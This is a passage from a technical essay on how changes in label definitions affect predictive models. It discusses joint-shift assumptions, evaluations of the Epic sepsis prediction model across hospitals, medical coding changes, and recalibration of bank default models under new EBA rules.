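**Sparse joint shift.** Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) introduced this assumption in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. Their motivating example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Departures rise in some states and fall in others, while customers with the same state and outcome look as they did before. The method weights the source cases so that their inputs match the target inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. These weights are unique if the remaining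 features differ enough between the classes. This requires most features not to have shifted, because if more than half can shift, there may be none left to distinguish the classes.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used COVID-19 test data. In the source sample, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the target sample, they raised the rate to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people, to imitate a variant that affects older people more. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. Their method estimated a change of 16.7 points, while confusion-matrix inversion estimated 26.3 and a method that assumes a pure input shift estimated 1.6.

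A rewritten definition can look like a sparse joint shift. If the hospital's data include severity, only severity and the label have changed, and patients with the same severity otherwise look as they did before. But the source archive contains no mild positives. The method reweights source cases, and no weight can turn zero mild positives into 30% of the target population. In *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, Tasche (2023) therefore requires that anything impossible in the source regime is also impossible in the target regime. Without such a condition, two regimes that have nothing in common can trivially satisfy the definition of sparse joint shift.

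Suppose instead that doctors sometimes broke the old rule and recorded mild cases as positive. The archive then contains some mild positives to reweight. But if these were random mistakes, mild positives and mild negatives look alike, so we can't tell from the other features how many mild cases are positive in the target regime, and the answer is still not unique.

He, Yang and Wang (2021) proposed **factorizable joint shift** in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* for samples with independent biases in the inputs and the labels. In their example, unhealthy people and rich people are both overrepresented at a hospital compared with the whole population. Tasche (2026) builds on an observation by Dong and colleagues in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* and shows that any such shift is equivalent to a base-rate shift followed by an input shift.

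Under this assumption, with two classes, the correct odds for every input change by the same factor, as they do in the prior-odds correction, though the factor need not equal the ratio of the prior odds. In the three-level example, the odds have to rise from 0.45 to 7 for flagged patients, a factor of about 16, and from 0.006 to 0.33 for unflagged patients, a factor of about 57, so no single factor is correct for both groups. Multiplying the odds also fails for a model that identifies severity perfectly, because a mild case has zero odds of being positive under the old rule, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

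### How much factorizable joint shift leaves undetermined

Even when the assumption is true, the target inputs alone don't determine the target base rate. He et al. point out that a method can always fit those inputs by attributing the whole change to an input shift. In *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, Tasche (2022) states more generally that the shift is not fully identifiable without target labels or further assumptions.

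The hospital's flags show how wide the range is. With the flag as the only input and 24% of target patients flagged, the base rate is 7.9% if the odds don't change, 17% (the answer from the confusion matrix) if they rise by a factor of 3.9, and 25.7% if they rise by a factor of 12.7. All three satisfy the assumption and reproduce the 24% flag rate exactly, so a good fit to the inputs is no evidence that any of them is right.

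Knowing the new base rate helps. Tasche (2022) proves that with two classes, the distribution of the target inputs and the target base rate together determine a unique factorizable shift. If the hospital learned from an audit that 40% of target patients were positive, the required factor would be about 49, giving probabilities of 95.7% for flagged patients and 22.4% for the others. These probabilities have the right average. For unflagged patients they are much closer to the truth than the prior-odds correction, but for flagged patients they are 8 points too high. The remaining error arises because the new definition doesn't satisfy the assumption of factorizable shift.

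Another way to get a single answer is to add a constraint. Tasche's 2026 paper examines the case where v(y) must equal the ratio of the new to the old label frequencies. The EM procedure then gives a candidate solution that starts from a pure base-rate shift. Under certain conditions, a further input shift can account for any remaining mismatch with the target inputs. This further shift doesn't affect p(y|x), so it leaves the corrected scores unchanged. Those scores are correct only if the constraint holds, which cannot be confirmed from the inputs.

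Tasche also extends EM to numeric labels, such as the size of an insurance claim, and finds that the estimate can depend on the starting point. In one example, the label can be any real number, but the only input has two possible values. The first value occurs in about 16% of source cases and 40% of target cases. Tasche ran EM from three starting points. Each run reproduced the 40% almost perfectly, but the estimated label distributions were clearly different from one another, and all differed from the answer under a pure input shift.

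The same thing happens if the hospital tries to estimate all three severity levels from the flag rate. The true mix of 60/30/10 gives a flag rate of 24%, but so do 78/0/22 and 46/54/0, to within rounding. When EM starts from the source mix of 80/15/5, it settles at about 65/21/14. Alexandari and colleagues' proof that EM cannot get stuck below the maximum does not help, because all these mixes fit equally well. A model with at least three sufficiently distinct scores could separate the levels, since each additional score adds an equation. If the hospital also knew the new definition, it could then add the mild and severe shares to get the new base rate.

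### How often the relation between inputs and labels changes

Many researchers believe that changes in p(y|x) are common. Zhang, Gong and colleagues write that p(y|x) usually changes from one regime to another, often at the same time as the input distribution. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts computer vision, where input shifts are prevalent because people label different images consistently, with tabular data, where changes in p(y|x) are prevalent because important variables are missing. For instance, two people with the same age, education and occupation may have different chances of earning a high income if they live in different states, and that difference can't be predicted from a table that omits the state.

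These are plausible reasons to expect such changes, but they don't show how often the changes happen. The contrast with images also has exceptions. For example, Castro and colleagues expect annotation policies to differ between medical centres. Tabular data are used in lending and medicine, but *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that research had paid little attention to how shifts affect them.

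Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained models on employment and income data from one state and estimated how much their accuracy would change in another. They did the same between years for insurance data. The table gives the typical error of each estimate, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Method | Employment | Income | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a pure input shift | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
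| Assumes a pure base-rate shift | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Assumes a sparse joint shift, better of two versions | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

If the inputs alone had changed, the first method should have done well, apart from estimation error. Its poor results suggest that p(y|x) often changed too, but they can't show in what share of cases, because some of the error may come from the method itself. In the insurance data, a base-rate shift explains nearly as much as the more flexible assumption.

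Such figures also don't measure how often definitions are rewritten, since p(y|x) can change for other reasons. Comparisons between states or years normally use one definition throughout, so they would miss most label-rule changes. An organisation can better judge its own risk from the revision history of its guidelines and recording manuals.

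## Checking a model against local labels: hospital risk scores

A hospital that buys a predictive model usually doesn't get the training data, so it can't relabel that data under its own definition of the outcome. But it can label its own patients under that definition and compare the model's scores with those labels. Researchers have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis.

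Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague and experts still debate the definition. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic record software, built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe it as a logistic regression that gives each inpatient a new score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic suggests alerting staff at a threshold between 5 and 8, and each hospital picks its own.

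### What the model learned to predict

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic took its sepsis labels from hospital billing and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model at Michigan, objects to both choices. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the same illness may get a code in one place and not in another. When clinicians miss a case of sepsis, the patient has no moment of intervention and probably no billing code, and so is labelled negative. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would give no warning for those patients, although they most need one.

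*Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* applied several definitions to the same 286,759 hospital encounters, and the share labeled as sepsis ranged from 4.4% to 11.3%. Diagnosis codes gave 7.2%. Sepsis-3, the definition most common in clinical research, identified 21,550 encounters, and the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified 12,494, but only 7,763 met both. The disagreement set for these two definitions contains 18,518 encounters, or 6.5% of the total, which is about twice the difference between their base rates. A model that detected Sepsis-3 perfectly would have a sensitivity of 62% and a precision of 36% against the CDC labels.

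### The Michigan test

A team at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with clinical labels for 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. A patient counted as positive by meeting the CDC's surveillance criteria, or by having a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. Diagnosis codes still played a part, but no longer sufficed by themselves. At an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

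| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. Its precision was 12%, and 7% of all patients had sepsis, so an alert only about doubled the odds of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

At this threshold, the alerts help only if missing a sepsis case is between about 7 and 17 times as harmful as a false alarm. Among patients with alerts, there were about 7 false alarms for each sepsis case, so if a miss is less harmful than 7 false alarms, the hospital would do better to ignore the alerts. Among the other patients, there were about 17 without sepsis for each missed case, so if a miss is more harmful than 17 false alarms, the hospital would do better to check every patient.

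Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes. It argued that the study used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* also reports Epic's claims that the model can identify patients up to four hours before clinicians do, and that customers can see its full formula.

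The point about tuning is fair, since a hospital might get better results after adjusting the model. The point about the threshold is weaker, because Michigan's threshold was within Epic's suggested range and a higher one would miss more than the 67% of cases already missed. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the AUROC. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and might otherwise have been missed. Finding them would matter a great deal, but it would have taken alerts on 38 hospitalizations to find each one.

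Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides "differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis". Epic and Michigan tested the scores against different labels. A difference in base rates alone could not explain the gap in AUROC, which leaves differences in the patients, in the rule for who has sepsis, and in the rule for when it starts.

### Scores from before treatment

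Kamran and colleagues show how much the timing of the scores matters. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and kept the model and the definition of sepsis fixed. They varied only the cutoff time for counting scores, and represented each hospitalization by its highest score up to that cutoff.

| Scores included | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
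|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which doctors measure when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Scores from before any such order had a precision of 5%, no better than picking patients at random.

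The drop from 0.87 to 0.62 is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Timing alone could therefore explain the whole disagreement, but Kamran and colleagues did not test this by recreating Epic's own evaluation.

An input recorded after clinicians act can make a useless model look good. Suppose a model's only input is whether anyone has ordered a blood culture, and doctors order one for 80% of the patients who have sepsis and 10% of the others. The model then has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85, all of which come from the doctors' judgement. Before any doctor has ordered a culture, the input is the same for everyone and the AUROC is 0.5. The model is therefore most accurate after doctors have ordered the cultures, when its output gives them no new information. Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage.

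The definition of a label can cause the same problem. If sepsis onset is defined as the moment a doctor orders antibiotics, the hours just before it will include the doctor's other preparations, such as laboratory tests. A model that relies on those tests will appear to predict sepsis when it is predicting the antibiotic order.

The Epic model used antibiotics as an input. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The evidence is good but incomplete, because evaluating a model at an earlier point also leaves it with less data. To allow for that, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.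 The Epic model's fell by 0.15, so having less and earlier data may explain more than half of the drop, and dependence on clinicians' actions is a plausible cause of the rest. The Epic model also did worse before treatment among patients with similar numbers of orders.

Comparing patients by their highest score may make those with sepsis rank lower, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. A patient whom doctors treat after three hours has few scores, while one who spends four days in hospital without treatment has hundreds. The AUROC of 0.47 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model ranked patients backwards.

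### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees and uses Sepsis-3 labels instead of billing codes, and hospitals can train it on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients.

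| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate among the patients tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

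On the same patients, the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model did better at every site, and it kept most of its advantage when the team counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. However, most of the new model's alerts were still false.

The labels also have weaknesses. The study's version of Sepsis-3 requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient who received no treatment for infection cannot count as a positive. Because the alerts were live, an alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which help make the patient a positive and the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model arrived, and note that the hospitals already had alerts from the old one, so any effect is probably modest. They also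 excluded patients who met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable then. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, to avoid the effect of live alerts. They trained it locally on Sepsis-3, then compared one set of scores for 198,494 encounters with three sets of labels. SEP-1 is the definition used for US hospital quality reports. The precision and warning times below come from thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

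| Definition | Base rate | AUROC | Precision | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, a definition it had not trained on, but its precision there was well below its precision under Sepsis-3 because SEP-1 cases were less than half as common. An alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 6 under SEP-1, 4 under Sepsis-3 and 3 under the CDC definition. Precision was also low under the CDC definition, but there because the alerts carried less information about the outcome. A hospital that wants to improve its quality reports and one that wants to track infections could reasonably reach different decisions from the same scores.

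Dutta and colleagues also checked for leakage. Counting only scores from before cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference under any definition, but counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly, but this is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. A hospital whose doctors order lactate early should run this check itself.

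### Counting patients or counting scores

Most of these figures are based on the highest score from each hospitalization. But staff receive alerts one at a time, and a model can look much worse when researchers evaluate it alert by alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the new Epic model both ways, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine in Boston. At the patient level, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for each true one. They then took the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

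Part of the difference comes from hindsight. For patients with sepsis, the first method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms, but ward staff can't know at the time when those eight hours begin. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which gave the model less time to raise a false alarm.

Many hospitals silence repeat alerts, and when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the average AUROC was 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms blocked later alerts closer to onset. The hourly results are also inexact, because they depend on the choice of time window. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores, with a four-hour window, and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86. A hospital should choose the unit of evaluation that matches its response, such as patients for a daily watchlist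 or alerts if each one interrupts a nurse.

### Why results differ between hospitals

The results from the four health systems show why a hospital cannot just take another hospital's error rates and adjust for its own base rate. At Michigan, the revised model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%. Combining those figures with MetroHealth's base rate of 1.8% gives a precision of 6%. MetroHealth's actual precision was 20%, because the model raised far fewer false alarms there. Thresholds do not transfer either. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14, but Emory could set it at 37.

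An earlier study of the original model compared its performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several health conditions. The frequency of sepsis is unlikely to be the direct cause, since a change in base rate alone doesn't affect AUROC. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. The comparison can't show which factor matters most, because it covers only nine hospitals and because sepsis, cancer and other illnesses are likely to occur together.

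Later comparisons within single health systems support their explanation. At Tufts, sepsis occurred in 0.7% of hospitalizations of patients under 34 and 7.0% of those over 69, and the revised model's AUROC was 0.87 for the younger group and 0.75 for the older one. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Including many healthy people who are easy to rank raises the overall AUROC. A hospital that plans to use the alerts on its wards should test the model on admitted patients.

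### The alert surge of 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts at four health systems in the week starting three weeks before each system's first Covid-19 case and the week starting three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

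The model may have been failing on patients with a disease absent from its training data. Another explanation, given in the study, is that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Cancelled surgery alone cannot explain all the alerts. Even if none of the absent patients would have had an alert, removing them would have left 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14%. The other 410 daily alerts must come from sicker patients, errors, or both.

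The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't separate these causes. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, despite a large difference in alerts. That is evidence against a breakdown in ranking, but AUROC would not show whether the scores had become too high for everyone with the virus. Reviewers could have checked for this by labelling a sample of alerts from before and after the first case. If precision had held steady or risen, sicker patients would be the better explanation, while a sharp fall would have suggested a problem with the model.

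Michigan did not need to know the cause before it paused the alerts, because the nurses could not keep up with them. Wong, Cao and colleagues add that even accurate alerts might have led to the wrong response, since many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

Alerts can also increase for reasons unrelated to a pandemic. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues tested a different set of models at two German hospitals (*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, 2024). At one hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common. The rise began before Covid-19. Patient records had been growing longer, so the model had more observations that could trigger an alert. At the other hospital, the alert rate stayed at about 13%.

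### When the recording system changes

Hospitals can also change how they record a diagnosis while the patients stay the same. In October 2015, the United States switched its diagnosis codes from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases to the tenth. The new list was about five times as long, and some old codes had no exact equivalent.

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, studied the effect of a change in medical codes in insurance claims from patients with coronary artery disease. They trained a neural network on data up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke, then tracked its AUROC monthly. The AUROC fell gradually at first, then rapidly between October and December 2015. They had already translated the old codes into new ones with an official conversion table and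 shortened them to broad categories, but some categories still at least doubled in frequency after the switch.

The timing is strong evidence that the switch hurt the model. A change in how common heart failure or stroke was can't explain the decline, because the team matched each patient who had the disease with one who did not, which fixed the base rate at 50%. It is harder to tell whether the damage came from the inputs or the labels, since both consist of codes. Lee and colleagues arrange their results by the date of the prediction, and the diagnosis comes at least 90 days later, so many predictions from the summer of 2015 already had outcomes under the new codes. If new labels had been the main problem, the rapid decline should have started that summer. It began in October, which fits a change in the inputs better.

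Lee and colleagues tried to repair the models by reweighting earlier patients so that their code frequencies matched those of newer patients. The gains were small. For heart failure, the accuracy of RETAIN, one of the networks they tested, rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. Reweighting adjusts for how often a code is used, but it can't correct for changes in which patients receive it.

In the German study, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues labelled sepsis and delirium from hospital discharge codes, and acute kidney injury from laboratory values using a standard set of criteria. They trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital and tested it on data from later years. AUROC was stable throughout. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at one hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the other. It did not shift for kidney injury at either hospital.

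Kidney injury was much more common than the other two conditions, so its calibration might have looked steadier only because there were more cases. The team reduced the size of the kidney data and then its base rate, and still found no shift. They suggest that discharge codes are more vulnerable to changes in coding policy than laboratory criteria are. This is a conjecture, as they did not examine the coding policies, and it doesn't fit well with their result for delirium at the second hospital, where the labels were code-based but calibration showed no evident shift. The shifts they did find had no measurable effect on the benefit of acting on the scores.

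The data the team left out contain better evidence of a recording change. Recorded delirium at the second hospital had increased sharply during extensive efforts to recognise and treat it. The team suspected that the earlier records had missed cases, so they dropped every year before 2017. They could test the coding explanation directly by having a reviewer diagnose a sample of discharges from each year under one fixed definition, then comparing those diagnoses with the original codes. If coding practice had changed, the codes and diagnoses would disagree more in some years than in others.

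## Carrying a model over to a new definition: bank default models

European banks had more than four years' notice of a change in the definition of loan default, whereas hospitals often discover a recording change only through its effects. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common standards for banks in the European Union, published a detailed new definition in September 2016 that applied from January 2021. Many banks had models built on their own older definitions, and the new rules came with instructions for carrying those models over.

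Bank default models help determine how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can calculate this from its own estimates instead of standard figures. The main estimate is the probability of default, usually over the next year. Another is the loss given default, the share of the debt that the bank loses when a borrower defaults. If a new definition counts more borrowers as being in default, a bank may need more capital even if borrowers' finances haven't changed.

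### The old rules and the new ones

EU law already treated borrowers as in default if they were more than 90 days late on a material debt, or if the bank thought they were unlikely to pay in full unless it took a step such as selling the collateral. Some countries allowed 180 days for certain loans. The law left many details open, and banks filled them in differently. The EBA's *Guidelines on the application of the definition of default under Article 178* (2016) and a companion standard on small arrears replaced many of these local choices.

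| | Before | From January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears too small to count | Limits varied between countries and banks | Arrears count only above €100 for retail borrowers or €500 for others, and above 1% of the debt |
| Late payments caused by errors | More than half of surveyed banks had no definition | Four listed situations, such as a failed payment system |
| Easier terms for a borrower in difficulty | Treatment varied | Default if the present value of the debt falls by more than 1% |
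| Return to good standing | Waiting periods varied | At least three months, or a year after such a restructuring |

Arrears on a retail debt have to exceed both €100 and 1% of the debt for 90 days in a row. For debts below €10,000, the €100 limit is the higher of the two. For a mortgage of €200,000, arrears have to exceed €2,000.

Whether a customer is labelled as a default can depend on when the bank starts counting days past due. Suppose a bank used to count from the first missed payment, whatever its size. A customer who owes €20,000 misses €150 on 1 January and another €150 on 1 February, then pays everything on 15 April. Under the old rule, the customer reached 90 days and defaulted at the start of April. Under the new rule, the count starts only on 1 February, when the arrears pass €200, so the customer pays before reaching 90 days and never defaults.

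A borrower can show signs of being unlikely to pay without missing a payment. These signs include bankruptcy, an accounting decision to treat the loan as impaired, and a sale of the debt at a credit-related loss of more than 5%. Each bank must also write its own list of further signs, such as a borrower's loss of regular income, so two banks that follow the guidelines can label the same borrower differently.

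The waiting period affects how many defaults a bank counts. If a customer catches up in May and falls behind again in July, a bank with no waiting period may record two defaults, while a bank with a three-month wait counts both lapses as one. For retail customers, a bank can also choose whether to label each loan or the borrower, so a credit card default may or may not cause the same person's mortgage to be labeled a default too.

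### What banks had to do

For banks that use their own models, the EBA set out a procedure:

1. Relabel the historical data under the new definition where possible.
2. Measure how the change affects every risk estimate and the capital requirement.
3. Add a margin of conservatism, an extra amount on top of the estimates, to allow for labels that remain inconsistent.
4. Have the bank's validation team check the changes, then notify the supervisor or apply for approval, depending on how significant they are.
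5. As defaults under the new definition accumulate, bring them into the data and reconsider the margin at each regular review.

The first step is easiest for late payments. A bank that kept daily balances and arrears can apply the new counting rule to its old records. The 1% test for restructured loans is harder because it requires the original interest rate and the payments expected before and after the change of terms. Some signs of unlikeliness to pay depend on a judgement that nobody made at the time and that the bank cannot calculate afterwards.

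Relabelling also can't recreate what the bank would have done under the new definition. If the new rule moves a default from April to July, the archive still records the money debt collectors recovered from April onwards. An analyst estimating the loss given default has to decide whether to count the recoveries from before July. Counting them makes the dates inconsistent, but leaving them out discards real recoveries. When the two dates are far apart, it is usually better to keep the early recoveries, provided the bank's collection process has stayed the same.

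Banks that use outside data, such as defaults pooled from several lenders, have to compare the definition of default behind that data with their own, item by item. For each difference, they must establish whether adopting their own definition would raise the default rate, lower it, or have an effect they can't determine. They then adjust the data or show that the difference is negligible. If they can do neither, they need a larger margin of conservatism. The EBA also tells banks to keep a register of every version of their default definition, because changes are likely to leave breaks in the historical data. Keeping such a register takes little effort and would help in any field where label rules change.

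### One step or two

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, let banks adopt the new definition in one step or two. In the one-step approach, a bank introduced the definition and recalibrated all the affected models at the same time. In the two-step approach, it introduced the definition first and recalibrated the models later.

The ECB offered the second route because the first would probably have counted as a material change to every model in a bank. Material changes need the supervisor's approval, so a bank would have had to prepare applications for all its models at once, and the supervisor would have had to review them.

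The one-step route keeps labels and predictions consistent from the first day, but the recalibration has to rely on default history rebuilt under the new rule. The two-step route gives a bank time to collect real defaults under the new rule, but in the meantime its models still predict defaults under the old one. If a model correctly predicts a default rate of 1.0% under the old rule and the new rule produces 1.2%, a routine check will show more defaults than predicted. The gap comes from the change in definition, but it could be mistaken for an economic downturn.

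Approval has since become faster. Under a reform the ECB (2026) announced in March, banks have been able since 1 October 2026 to implement material changes to their credit-risk models shortly after submitting a complete application. This weakens the administrative case for two steps, but banks that recalibrate early still have few real defaults to work with.

### How far default rates moved

Before settling the rules, the European Banking Authority (EBA) asked banks to estimate their effect. *Results from the data collection exercise on the proposed regulatory changes* (EBA, 2016), published alongside the guidelines, covers 41 banks that used their own models. Each bank chose a sample of loans and estimated the sample's default rate under the current and proposed definitions, a form of double labelling. The banks also estimated the cure rate, the share of defaulted borrowers who return to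 good standing. The table gives average relative changes, so a 10% rise would take a default rate of 2.0% to 2.2%.

| Type of loan | Default rate | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to small and medium-sized companies | +10% | +9% |
| Retail loans to small businesses | +14% | +9% |
| Retail loans to individuals | +40% | +35% |
| Revolving credit, such as credit cards | −17% | −34% |
| Mortgages to small businesses | +34% | +20% |
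| Mortgages to individuals | +23% | +6% |

The two rates moved in the same direction for every type of loan. One would expect this if the new rules mainly added or removed mild cases, since borrowers who only just meet the definition are more likely to recover. The mix of defaulted borrowers therefore changed along with their number, which violates the main assumption of the prior-odds correction. The pattern is weakest for individuals' mortgages, where the cure rate rose by 6% in relative terms but fell slightly when the EBA averaged the changes in percentage points.

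Individual clauses of the new definition moved default rates in different directions. The proposed limits on small arrears raised the default rate by 25% for individuals' retail loans and lowered it by 22% for revolving credit. Treating more accounting losses as signs of default raised the rate by 21% for individuals' mortgages. The three-month waiting period before a borrower can leave default lowered rates by 3% to 4% for most retail loans, probably because it merged repeated lapses into one default. A stricter exit rule can therefore lower the recorded default rate even though it keeps borrowers in default for longer.

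The effect on capital was small on average. Banks' core capital ratio, which compares their highest-quality capital with their risk-weighted loans and other assets, fell by about 0.16 percentage points.

These figures are rough forecasts. Participation was voluntary, banks used their own judgement, and the estimates for revolving credit came from 5 to 11 banks. The EBA also tested different limits from the ones it adopted. For retail loans, it tested a €200 limit with no percentage test. The final €100 limit catches more small debts, but the added 1% test excludes some arrears on large ones, so the adopted limits could produce more or fewer defaults than the tested ones.

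Comparing recorded default rates before and after January 2021 would not isolate the effect of the new definition, because the economy changes too. With the new definition applied retrospectively, the default rate on one European bank's retail mortgages rose from 0.57% in 2009 to 2.62% in 2013, a much larger change than the 23% in the table. Double labelling avoids this problem.

### Two grades and one scaling factor

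The simplest way to recalibrate is to multiply every probability by the ratio of the new default rate to the old one. An invented bank with two grades of borrower, and 5,000 loans in each, illustrates the problem with this method.

| | Safer grade | Riskier grade | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, old definition | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Defaults, new definition | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| Old probability | 0.40% | 3.60% | 2.00% |
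| Scaled by 240/200 = 1.2 | 0.48% | 4.32% | 2.40% |
| True probability, new definition | 1.00% | 3.80% | 2.40% |

The scaled probabilities predict 24 defaults in the safer grade and 216 in the riskier one. The total is exactly right, so a check on the whole portfolio would not reveal that the bank underestimates the risk of its safer borrowers by about half and overestimates the risk of the others. The prior-odds correction gives almost the same probabilities, 0.48% and 4.31%.

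Three quarters of the additional defaults are in the safer grade. That could happen if the new rule counts short lapses by people who can afford to pay, since such lapses have little to do with the risks the old model measured.

A margin of conservatism is a clumsy remedy here, because raising the safer grade to 1.0% would mean more than doubling every scaled probability, which would put the riskier grade at 9%. Separate factors of 2.5 and 1.06 solve the problem, but estimating each factor requires enough defaults in its grade. With 5,000 loans and 50 defaults, the 95% range for the safer grade is about 0.7% to 1.3%, which clearly excludes 0.48%. With 500 loans and 5 defaults, the range is about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the bank couldn't rule it out. Estimates from small grades can also come out in the wrong order, with the safer grade appearing riskier.

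An intermediate option, similar to the recalibration that Godau and colleagues used for medical images, is to fit a slope a and a constant b for the whole model:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

In the example, a = 0.61 and b = −1.22 reproduce both true rates. A slope well below 1 means that the old score separates the new positives from the new negatives less sharply than it separated the old ones. With more than two grades, a and b may not fit every grade, but estimating them takes far less data than estimating a separate factor for each.

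The bank also needs to update its estimate of the loss given default. Suppose it loses 40% of the debt in an old-style default but only 5% in one of the 30 that the new rule adds to the safer grade. The average loss per default in that grade is then 19%. If the bank corrected the probability to 1.0% but kept the old loss figure, it would expect to lose 0.40% of its lending there, about twice the true 0.19%.

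### Recalibrating with few new defaults

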